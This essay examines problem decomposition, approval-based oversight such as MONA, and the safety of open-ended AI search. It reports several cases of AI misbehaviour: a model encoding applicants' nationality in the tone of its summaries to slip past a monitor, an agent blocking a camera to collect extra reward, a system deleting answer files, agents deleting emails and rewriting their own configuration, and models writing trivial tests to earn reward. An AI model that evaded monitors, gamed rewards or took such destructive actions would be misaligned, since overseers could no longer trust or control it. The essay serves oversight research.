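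A tree can therefore lose a stepping stone even after somebody has found it. Suppose a subquestion is how fast certain bacteria grow, and mould gets into a dish and kills them. Someone who only has to report a growth rate would throw the dish away and miss the discovery of penicillin. Splitting a problem can also separate facts that are useful only together. An engineer trying to fix a laser may not know that a small change to the software, which is handled in another branch of the tree, would make the fix unnecessary.

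### A person consulting copies of himself

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplifying weak experts, described an idealised tree. A man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thought it was the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely. He did not know whether a real system built this way could be as capable as the model it was made from.

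Hugh has an endless supply of copies, so he could investigate every unlikely idea he can think of. But his copies share his knowledge and blind spots. A copy working on a different subquestion may think of something new, but if Hugh would dismiss an idea at the top of the tree, his copies will probably dismiss it further down too.

### Ought's experiments with people

In practice, subquestion trees have budgets, and Ought (2018) found that splitting work uses them up quickly. In late 2018, it ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought expected that the groups could learn to answer such questions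 reliably with more practice and time, and described the approach as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

Ought also tried a relay, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Volunteer programmers each worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to the next person. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In 48 hours of total work, the 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people, and a one-line bug remained at the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes. The volunteers were inexperienced and spread thinly over the puzzles, so the low success rate doesn't show that splitting such work is hopeless. Everyone also saw the whole puzzle, so the relay only loosely tests subquestion trees.

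In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work to splitting up the evaluation of answers. A judge who could read no more than 650 characters decided which of two experts was honestly describing a music review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a different judge then chose between the experts' answers to each one. One tree was still unfinished after more than two months, 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people. To make trees finish, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which left out all the others. It had also hoped that participants would develop good questioning strategies as they played, but concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies full time.

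The best results came from a simpler test on film reviews. In Ought (2020), experts made true or false claims about 49 reviews and supported them with subclaims and short quotations. Other participants each judged one step of an argument without seeing the rest, and a claim passed only if every step looked sound. With settings the researchers chose after seeing the data, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly (69 percent). It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. With other settings, accuracy was between 55 and 59 percent, not far above guessing.

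At a laxer setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. Six true claims failed partly because the evidence for them was too ambiguous or indirect to fit in a small tree. In one review, a long paragraph made it clear that the critic liked the film, although the critic never said so in any single sentence. People who see only one piece of a problem are apparently much better at checking the evidence in front of them than at noticing that evidence is missing.

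None of these experiments tested whether a subquestion tree can lead to an unexpected discovery, because every task had an answer that somebody already knew. The results do show that splitting a question can take a lot of resources. The more resources each question takes, the fewer questions anyone can try that seem unlikely to help.

### Language models follow a plan better than they find one

Language models have made it much easier to split up a problem. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered a single move, and the program repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other.

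Suppose that each answer is wrong once in 1,000 times. Without voting, the program would almost certainly go wrong within 10,000 moves. If there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the chance that it wins the vote is

0.001³ / (0.001³ + 0.999³) ≈ 1 in a billion,

so a million moves have only about a 0.1 percent chance of containing a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every model call the strategy for solving the puzzle, to test execution separately from insight. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or one that is too hard to discover. In an early follow-up, agents proposed and voted on ways to split up long multiplications. The results were promising, but multiplication already has a well-known method.

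Yang and colleagues proved that any problem a computer can solve can be decomposed into subquestions. Their proof breaks a computation into questions about the state of the machine at a particular time and place in its memory. Anyone who already has a procedure can therefore turn it into a tree of small questions, but the proof doesn't help them find the procedure in the first place.

Other studies find that decomposition has limits even on ordinary questions. In *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), a system broke 82 questions about databases into 258 subquestions before turning them into queries. People judged 96.9 percent of the subquestions valid, but the system still made mistakes when it combined the parts. On school arithmetic problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports 92.3 percent accuracy for a method that planned and carried out separate subtasks, and 93.2 percent for step-by-step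 reasoning, which used about a sixth as much text. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), about two thirds of the disagreements between direct and decomposed answers came from facts the model lacked, which splitting the question could not supply.

### Would anyone ask for a donut?

The ancestors of Picbreeder's Skull included images resembling a crescent, a donut and a dish. Someone who wanted a skull and worked backwards would probably ask how to draw the outline, the eye sockets and the teeth, and how to make the two sides match. The donut could qualify as a way of drawing an eye socket. The dish is harder to justify, and a relevance filter would probably drop it.

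A program that compares pixels has no way to favour a donut as a step towards the Skull, but someone who understands how the networks draw could ask for a ring because it needs the same kind of symmetry as a face. The tree also doesn't need to follow the route that Picbreeder's users took. Gradient descent later reproduced the Skull without breeding any donuts, so leaving out an ancestor matters only if the other routes fail or are much longer.

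The simulations of mazes, walking robots and image breeding didn't test subquestion trees, so their results apply to trees only by analogy. The simulations don't measure how often a person or a model that can reason about causes would dismiss a necessary step.

### When random questions beat a filter

In a simple model, a goal requires a step that looks irrelevant, and the relevance filter lets it through with probability *p*. A search that ignores relevance and asks *k* questions chosen at random from *N* unrelated candidates, one of which is the step, finds it with probability *k*/*N*. Random exploration is therefore more likely to find the step only if *k*/*N* is greater than *p*.

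Now suppose the goal requires three such steps, *p* is 10 percent, and each step allows 20 random questions. The table also shows what happens if we keep the filter and use the random questions whenever it drops a step.

| Method | Chance of finding one step | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 10% | 0.1% |
| Random questions, *N* = 100 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Random questions, *N* = 1,000 | 2% | 0.0008% |
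| Filter plus random questions, *N* = 100 | 28% | 2.2% |
| Filter plus random questions, *N* = 1,000 | 11.8% | 0.16% |

With these numbers, the two methods tie at 200 candidates. Someone working on an open research problem could ask far more than 200 unrelated questions, so even a poor filter will usually do better than choosing at random. Using both methods is better still, but the random questions take extra work and add little when there are 1,000 candidates.

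The model favours random exploration by assuming that people recognise the right step when they find it. If they do so only half the time, random exploration with 100 candidates has a 10 percent chance per step, the same as the filter. But the model also favours the filter by assuming that each judgement is independent. A person who thinks a question is irrelevant today will probably think so tomorrow, whereas repeated random draws without replacement would cover all 100 candidates in five rounds.

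How a group combines its judgements also matters. If each of ten members independently has a 10 percent chance of seeing why a question matters, and any one of them can approve it, the question is approved 65 percent of the time. If they vote until one side leads by three, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, it is approved about 0.14 percent of the time. Voting is good at removing errors in execution, but here the minority is right, so voting usually rejects the question. Letting any member approve a question would also admit many more useless ones, and it would do little for Hugh, whose copies aren't independent.

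Nobody has measured *p* or *N* for real research. One way to estimate *p* would be to take recent results that used a surprising tool, show experts each problem as it stood beforehand with a list of possible tools, and count how often they would have investigated the one that worked.

### Asking what else is worth exploring

Adding the question "What else is worth exploring?" to the tree, as defenders of decomposition might suggest, would help only if its answers get a meaningful share of the resources before anyone has to explain how they serve the goal. Otherwise, the requirement to serve the goal still filters the answers, one level further down the tree.

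The best evidence for this reply comes from ByteDance's theorem prover, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025). In its most expensive setting, a language model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about a problem without committing to an approach. For a problem about an unknown function, it might guess that the function is periodic or that it never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove every conjecture, and only afterwards removes the proved ones that seem unrelated to the goal. It then uses a few hundred of the rest to attempt the main proof. The lemmas it had rarely managed to prove were often crucial. This setting produced proofs of three hard problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

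In a companion system for geometry, the researchers hid the goal more thoroughly. They trained its language model, which suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, without showing it the statement to be proved. They also tried a model that estimated how many steps remained, but found that its large errors could make an extensive search worse.

Neither result shows that broad exploration is necessary. The researchers don't report a version of the high-compute setting that used the same computation on goal-directed lemmas. All 5,000 conjectures were also about the problem at hand, so the system searched a fairly small set of candidates, and it could check each one automatically. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another olympiad-level prover. It takes its candidate lemmas from an informal proof of the target, so every lemma has a purpose from the beginning.

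### Borrowing from a library

A tree can also use results that people found for other reasons. For this to replace exploration, somebody must already have found and recorded the missing step, and whoever needs it must be able to find it and recognise its use. This happened when OpenAI's agents used a published method to prove blowup, and when a search of the scientific literature helped an AlphaEvolve-style system that had stalled on predicting molecular properties.

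Libraries that AI systems build for themselves have a weaker record. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas while it works through a set of problems. Of 189 successful proofs with GPT-4o mini, 13 copied a stored lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared in more than one proof. On a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o solved 29.3 percent and a simpler method solved 23.1 percent. But each of LEGO-Prover's attempts cost about six times as much, and with equal budgets its score fell to 23.8 percent. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) had already found that reuse played a limited role in LEGO-Prover and in a second system, which stores Python functions.

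LEGO-Prover's lemmas began as requests for help with particular problems, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that they were too specific to be useful elsewhere. One would expect this if a relevance filter decides what goes into the library, but the system's retrieval method also limited reuse, and the models were weak by late 2026 standards. *DreamProver* (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt at a transferable library. Its system breaks theorems it can't prove into simpler ones and attempts harder theorems using the lemmas it has learned. But it still gets new lemmas by working backwards from theorems somebody chose.

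The library reply is therefore strongest when people with many different aims have filled the library. It is a good reason to let a directed project draw on everyone else's work, but it depends on other people continuing to do work that nobody on the project would have asked for.

### Seeing connections that people miss

One could still reply that a capable model may recognise the relevance of a step that people would dismiss, which means a higher *p* in the simple model. To find three unlikely-looking steps half the time, the capable model would need a *p* of about 79 percent, including for connections that nobody has written down.

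Models have improved at ordinary decomposition. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2 to break down estimation questions like the one about the frog, and its steps matched the human ones 15 percent of the time. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, people judged nearly all the subquestions valid. The tasks were different, but both studies measured whether a model's subquestions seemed sensible to people. A model that produced useful subquestions people didn't recognize as useful might score worse on such a test.

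*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) hints that general ability matters more for work that can't be split. Only one of its five tasks, naming an unlabelled shape from a description, could not be split. Accuracy on that task rose unevenly from 67 percent with the smallest model to 100 percent with the strongest, while results on the other four hardly changed. Judging whether an unfamiliar idea is relevant may be more like naming the shape than like the routine tasks, but nobody has tested that.

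The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are better evidence, because Anthropic's model used known tools in a way that specialists had missed. They show that a model can find a new use for a known result, but not that it would look for a result that didn't exist yet. Even having the right idea isn't always enough, since naming the expert's approach made Ran and colleagues' GPU kernel searches worse more often than better.

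## Oversight by approval and its cost to exploration

In approval-based oversight, an overseer judges each step an AI system takes, and the system acts on that judgement or learns from it. The aim is to make the system safer, but this may prevent some discoveries. Like someone pruning a subquestion tree, an overseer who rewards or permits only the steps that look useful may rule out a stepping stone whose use nobody can see yet.

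### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano proposed this form of oversight in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains it with an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how each available action would be rated if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected mistakes to do limited damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem.

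The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good the decisions can be. Arthur would never play a brilliant chess move that Hugh would call a blunder.

Christiano suggested several ways to raise this limit. Arthur only has to predict Hugh's ratings, so these can be the ratings Hugh would give if he had many hours, powerful computers and a team of assistants. Hugh could also rate how a chess program explores possible moves, instead of rating the move it chooses. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that such agents could be as useful as agents that pursue goals.

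### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, especially when the hack takes more than one step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

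reward now + expected total of later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term, so that training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval.

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how much an action will help later, made without seeing its results. The system gains nothing by setting up a trick that works only several steps later, unless the overseer happens to approve of the set-up.

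Suppose that in the finger trap, pulling earns 1 point now and nothing later, while pushing earns nothing now but leads to an escape worth 10. Ordinary training favours pushing, provided the system tries it often enough to discover the escape. Under MONA, an overseer who expects no later benefit from either move gives both an approval of 0, so pulling wins by 1 to 0. If the overseer instead gives pushing an approval of 2, pushing wins, even though 2 is far below the escape's value of 10.

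*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Rewards for individual steps are guaranteed to preserve the best final outcome only if the actions they favour most also lead to it. An overseer can therefore badly misjudge a stepping stone's value, as long as they still rank it above the alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approvals correctly predict how well that expert would do after each possible action.

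### Loans and nationality

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to judge invented loan applications. They built the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Cash flow predicted the right decision only 70 percent of the time. The researchers wanted the model to ignore nationality, although using it would earn more reward.

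The model first summarised the application, and a second language model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The first model then made its decision from the summary alone, gaining 1 point if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. A model that relies on cash flow can average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 points.

Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score, because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The monitor almost never flagged this. For a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, the model described her debts as very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the model stressed how little money she had left.

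With MONA, the model received the same rewards, but the points for the decision no longer influenced how it learned to write summaries. It scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference. That was about 0.6 points per application less than without MONA, or 30 percentage points of accuracy, and all of the lost points had come from the misbehaviour the researchers wanted to prevent.

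The experiment is good evidence that MONA can stop a two-step trick that a monitor misses. It doesn't test whether MONA also prevents discoveries, because the data contained no legitimate but surprising strategy for the model to find. In a programming experiment, MONA produced better programs than ordinary training, which had led the model to earn more reward by writing trivial tests for its own code.

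### The argument that oversight costs discoveries

The competitiveness cost of an oversight method is the performance a system loses under it. If this cost is high, developers who supervise their systems closely may fall behind those who don't, and feel pressure to supervise less. The argument that approval has a high competitiveness cost has four steps.

| Step in the argument | What it depends on |
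|---|---|
| 1. Some valuable results require a stepping stone that looks worthless to the overseer | The weak claim, extended from automatic scores to an overseer's judgement |
| 2. The overseer doesn't approve it, so the system doesn't take it | The overseer's foresight, and whether anyone can explain the step's use in advance |
| 3. A less supervised rival takes it and finds what lies beyond | How widely the rival explores, and whether it recognises what it has found |
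| 4. This happens often enough to put overseen systems at a general disadvantage | The strong claim, or a few missed discoveries of enormous value |

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that oversight by approval can hinder exploration. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty learning it because the overseer would not have seen its value. However, AlphaGo found the move while pursuing a fixed objective, winning the game, so the example doesn't support the claim that aiming at a goal prevents discoveries.

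The overseer's lack of foresight also matters less if the system can explain itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting an agent argue for an action before the overseer rates it, though this makes it easier to win approval for a bad action with a persuasive argument. A sensible overseer can also approve an experiment for what it might teach. The hardest cases are stepping stones whose use neither the overseer nor the system can foresee.

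The rival's advantage is the weakest part of the argument. A system that trains only on final results has less supervision, but it is still pursuing an objective. Lehman and Stanley's fitness-based search had no overseer, and it rarely solved the hard maze. If the strong claim is right, an unsupervised rival that aims at ambitious results should usually miss them too. The rival gains an advantage only if it also explores widely, and it must spend resources on all the exploration that leads nowhere. With less supervision, it may also find a way to cheat instead of making a discovery.

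### Paying people to fail early

The closest evidence about people comes from research on pay. The economist Gustavo Manso modelled how to pay someone who can either use a familiar method or try a new one, and published the full model in 2011. According to *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), the best contract for encouraging exploration pays more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure. It may even pay more for two failures than for a success followed by a failure.

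Suppose a familiar method works half the time. A new method has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case it works 90 percent of the time, and otherwise it works 10 percent of the time. It succeeds on the first attempt only 42 percent of the time, but someone who tries it can keep using it if it works and return to the familiar method if it doesn't.

| Results in two rounds | If the worker tries the new method | If the worker keeps the familiar method |
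|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 33% | 25% |
| Success, failure | 9% | 25% |
| Failure, success | 29% | 25% |
| Failure, failure | 29% | 25% |

A success followed by a failure is the clearest sign that the worker didn't explore, so an employer who wants exploration should pay least for that outcome. Paying equally for every success gives the worker little reason to explore, since the expected number of successes is 1.04 with the new method and 1.00 with the familiar one. If the employer pays only for success in the second round, the chance of being paid is 62 percent with the new method and 50 percent with the familiar one.

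Tolerating early failure doesn't always help. If the new method had only a 10 percent chance of being good, trying it would reduce success in the first round and bring no improvement in the second. The worker also needs time to use what they learned from the first attempt.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested this idea with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They chose its location, its prices and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content, which gave more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district, but the most profitable location was the school, which needed a very different recipe and price. Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to pay schemes that paid in francs, the game's currency.

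| Pay scheme | People | Share at the best location in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the profits from rounds 11 to 20 | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are below 800 francs, with 250 francs in compensation | 78 | 65% |
| A fixed wage of 50 francs per round | 51 | 60% |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11 to 20, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are below 800 francs, with no compensation | 71 | 45% |
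| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |

The most successful group could fail in the first half without losing pay, but knew that their pay would later depend on profits. People on a fixed wage could also fail without losing pay, but they explored less systematically. Only 55 percent kept careful records, compared with 82 percent of the most successful group. A goal therefore seems to have helped people explore, as long as their pay didn't depend on it too soon.

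The threat of ending the game early is the closest parallel to an overseer stopping work that doesn't look promising. It lowered the share of participants at the best location from 80 to 45 percent. But Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploring would pay, and participants could avoid an early end by staying in the business district. The experiment shows that early checks can discourage useful exploration, but not how often they do so in real research. Because nobody rated individual choices, it also tests approval only indirectly. The Howard Hughes investigators, who had longer and more forgiving funding than their colleagues, provide some support from outside the laboratory. The AEA RCT Registry lists a replication of the lemonade experiment as ongoing.

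### Leaving room to explore

Developers can't directly copy the best pay scheme into MONA, because the scheme rewards eventual results and MONA's protection depends on not rewarding them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each loan summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made from it, the system learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

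Alternatively, an overseer could approve a budget for exploration, such as 10 percent of a system's computing time, without asking what each step is for. The overseer can still check how much of the budget the system uses, which tools it can use and what it finds. But the system could use the budget for the early steps of a plan that the overseer would have refused, and rewarding it for the results would encourage such plans.

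A version of MONA with an adjustable horizon shows this trade-off on a small scale. It counts real rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on the overseer's forecast after that. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Camera Dropbox, a grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then collect a reward for both boxes. Longer horizons tended to improve performance but made this cheating more common. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. An exploration budget should therefore allow fewer steps than the shortest dangerous trick needs, but in practice nobody knows that number.

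The overseer could also approve a method of search instead of each step, as in Christiano's suggestion about chess. The method might be a rule that keeps the best candidate of each kind, or one that tries a random question for every ten that look relevant. The overseer can inspect the rule, test it on problems with known answers and check that the system follows it, but can't predict where it will lead. Christiano accepts that many small approved decisions may add up to one too subtle for the overseer to understand.

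The risk of abuse depends on what the rule selects. A MAP-Elites grid can preserve candidates that exploit a fault in the scoring, like AlphaEvolve's server-crashing prompts. Approving such a rule lets results guide the search again. A system that helps write the rule could also steer the search by choosing which differences between candidates count.

An overseer could instead approve every step that looks safe, whether or not it looks useful. The overseer would then only have to check for harm, such as deleting files. Farquhar and colleagues consider fixed safety limits sensible for a system that manages a data centre, but warn that such limits are hard to draw in the wider world, where there are many ways to achieve the same result. A harmful plan can also consist of steps that each look safe. In Camera Dropbox, pushing a box across the grid is harmless until the box blocks the camera.

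A safety requirement alone also doesn't determine what a system should do. If the system is rewarded for results, the arrangement resembles ordinary training in the loan experiment, where summaries passed the monitor but still conveyed nationality. Approving whatever is safe probably works best in areas such as pure mathematics, where a useless lemma wastes computing time but does little other harm.

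### Has anyone measured the cost?

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that the trade-off between safety and performance needs more empirical work. In the paper, Farquhar and colleagues had advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct.

In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, the researchers tested imperfect oversight once, by adding random errors to the overseer's forecasts. The agent then needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating. This is encouraging, though random errors make the overseer sometimes overrate an unfamiliar step and sometimes underrate it. The argument that approval hinders exploration is about an overseer who underrates the same stepping stone every time.

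In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the overseer with simple programs trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 percent of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

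Lost exploration probably explains little of this enormous apparent competitiveness cost. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The agent also had little opportunity to cheat because it failed at nearly everything.

Recent work suggests that process rewards, which score each step of a model's reasoning, can sometimes encourage exploration. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) considers two attempts at a problem that share their first two steps before one succeeds and the other makes a mistake. A reward for the final answer reinforces only the successful attempt. The paper proposes also rewarding the shared steps in the failed attempt and penalising only the mistake, which makes the model more likely to find other correct ways to continue. *Recycling Failures* (2026) also uses judgements of each step to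 learn from failed attempts. *ExTra* (2026) adds a reward for novelty on easy problems to encourage different correct solutions.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process rewards can produce unnecessarily long reasoning. More importantly, judging that a step is correct is different from forecasting that it will be useful. A correct step can pass even if it seems pointless, so these methods are more like approving whatever is safe than like MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that scoring steps doesn't prevent reward hacking if training still rewards the system for later results.

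None of these studies measured how many discoveries an AI system loses because its overseer doesn't see the value of a step. Ran and colleagues' GPU kernels would make a good test, because the expert's approach usually starts out slower than the current best. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same budget, rewarding one for approval from overseers who don't know the expert's approach and the other for final speed, and compare how often each copy finds that approach. A third copy with an exploration budget would show how much such a budget could reduce any difference.

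## Overseeing systems that have no fixed objective

An overseer who approves steps one at a time has to forecast how much each will help. People build open-ended systems to keep producing new and worthwhile results without a fixed final goal. This makes the forecast harder, because nobody has said what the steps should help achieve.

### A definition that depends on the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if its outputs stay both novel and learnable for that observer. Both conditions concern the observer's expected error, *E*(*t*, *T*), in predicting output number *T* after studying the first *t* outputs.

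- The outputs are novel if, for any fixed *t*, there is always a later output with a larger error.
- They are learnable if, for any fixed *T*, the error falls as *t* grows.

Suppose a system designs aircraft and an engineering student tries to predict its designs. The student's errors might look like this:

| Designs studied so far | Error on design 40 | Error on design 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 |
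| 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 |

The errors rise from left to right, so the designs are novel, and fall from top to bottom, so the student is learning. This makes the system open-ended for the student, but not for two other observers that Hughes and colleagues describe. A mouse would find the designs new but learn nothing from them, while an alien who already knew everything about aircraft would understand them but find nothing new.

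Television static isn't novel in this sense, because once a viewer knows that every picture is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels may be novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Suppose the designes become so complicated that the student's error on design 80 stays at 9 whether the student has seen 10, 20 or 30 designs. The system is no longer open-ended for the student, even if it works as before. Hughes and colleagues expect this to happen to an average player who studies the Go program AlphaZero, whose style eventually becomes too unusual for the player to learn from. They argue that a system people can't follow is unsafe as well as less useful, because nobody can give it informed guidance. An AI observer with a better memory might still find the system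 open-ended, so Hughes and colleagues want human observers to take priority on safety.

The definition covers a system's outputs but not its aims. AlphaGo counts as open-ended, although it had the fixed aim of winning. A series of steadily improving weapons could count too, so an overseer can't use the definition to judge whether the results are worth having.

### A stepping stone, an error or a danger

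With a fixed objective, an overseer can at least watch the score and investigate when it changes suddenly. A search for novelty has no measure of progress, and it is supposed to produce strange results. A strange result may be a stepping stone, an error or a danger, and finding out which can take some work.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them. Three of these began with a result that looked too good to be true:

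- Researchers used MAP-Elites to breed fast gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, grouping them by how often each foot touched the ground. They expected the cell for gaits that never used the feet to stay empty, but the program filled it with a robot that walked on its elbows. The solution was valid.
- Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got near-perfect scores. The software was applying such enormous force that the simulator's number overflowed and came out as zero. The result was an error, and on a real aircraft it would have been a disaster.
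- A system for repairing faulty programs suddenly produced many perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every candidate. This was a destructive act as well as an error.

The researchers could tell these cases apart only by finding out how each result worked. Some results fit more than one category. For example, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that distinguished two signals perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of one chip.

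Most of these accounts, including the aircraft and the deleted files, come from searches that had a fitness function, so they don't show that searches without a goal are more dangerous. Even the elbow-walking robot came from a program that rewarded speed. Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 accounts from other areas of AI and conclude that language models have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

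### Two opposite worries

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why designers have less control over an open-ended search than over an ordinary one. It distinguishes what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents want. The reward in an ordinary search usually expresses what the designer wants directly, whereas in an open-ended search it is a guess about which conditions will lead to good results.

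Ecoffet and colleagues use the example of biological evolution, treated as if someone had set it up to produce a beneficial intelligence. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, and it produced intelligent humans with desires such as hunger, which once helped them survive but now often lead to obesity. A designer who works this indirectly is more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and mostly propose research, because they think nobody yet knows whether open-ended searches can be both creative and controllable.

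In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) take the firmer position that developers must build in oversight and limits before deploying these systems widely. They argue that testing a system once is not enough, because outputs that look safe today may lead to later ones that aren't. They support this with the novelty condition, under which an observer at any given time will find some later outputs harder to predict.

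That argument assumes that the observer stops learning at that time. Under the learnability condition, someone who keeps studying the outputs gets better at predicting them. It is therefore a strong argument against approving a system once and leaving it to run, but a weaker one against continuous review, which Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend. Unpredictable outputs also aren't necessarily harmful.

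Sheth and colleagues take their examples from OpenClaw, a system of AI agents they describe as a precursor of open-ended AI. One agent deleted a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The first agent was still pursuing its assigned task, so having a goal did not prevent the failure. The second case is a better example of the gradual drift that concerns Sheth and colleagues.

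They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. This is plausible when human reviewers are the bottleneck, but they don't prove it in general. A more accurate simulator, for instance, might catch more errors and let reviewers work faster.

The opposite worry is that pursuing a fixed objective hard is more dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the standard thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI whose only aim is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They point out that humans, by contrast, achieved much of what they value by departing from what evolution rewarded. On this view, a search with no single goal may be safer because it doesn't push one flawed measure to an extreme. Many of the surprises in the 2018 collection arose because a search optimized a flawed score.

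A search with a goal reaches harmful results if they score well, while a search for novelty reaches them because they are new and will probably try more of them as it covers more of the space. An open-ended search may also produce agents that pursue harmful goals of their own, so dropping the search's goal doesn't remove the paperclip problem. Neither kind of search is safer in general, and the risk depends largely on what the system can do and what its overseers check.

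### Checks that need no goal

Overseers can limit a system's actions without deciding what it is for. Sheth and colleagues suggest confining it to a test environment, restricting what it can do in the real world, and keeping exploration within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe. If that distance is always measured from the original safe behaviours, the limit blocks long chains of stepping stones. If every approved result becomes a new starting point, ten approved steps of one unit each can take the system ten units away, which allows a slow drift towards something that nobody would have approved at the outset.

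A limit may also be weaker than it looks. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and expected the arm to do little more than push a box around. MAP-Elites found movements that forced the gripper open against the box, so the arm could still pick the box up.

A minimum standard for what the search keeps doesn't require a measure of progress either, but it can exclude valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose trial normally ended if its torso dropped too low. When Batra and colleagues removed that rule, their search produced a behavior in which the robot fell over and propelled itself with its hips, hardly using its feet. Someone studying all the ways a body can move would want to keep that result, but it might not suit a robot designed to walk among people.

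Ecoffet and colleagues propose a stricter test for safety criteria, in which a program must fill certain cells of a MAP-Elites grid with good solutions without ever finding good solutions for a list of forbidden cells. This is difficult because a candidate's behavior is often unknown until the program tries it.

People can also review the archive. Sheth and colleagues warn that results from open-ended systems are hard to reproduce and trace, but a result that can't be reproduced may still be traceable. Nobody expects to breed Picbreeder's Skull again from scratch, yet researchers can follow its ancestry in the site's records. The bigger difficulty is the number of results to review. If 10 of 1,000 archived results are dangerous and a reviewer inspects 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous result is about 40 percent. Reviewers could do better by starting with the results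 whose possible effects are most serious.

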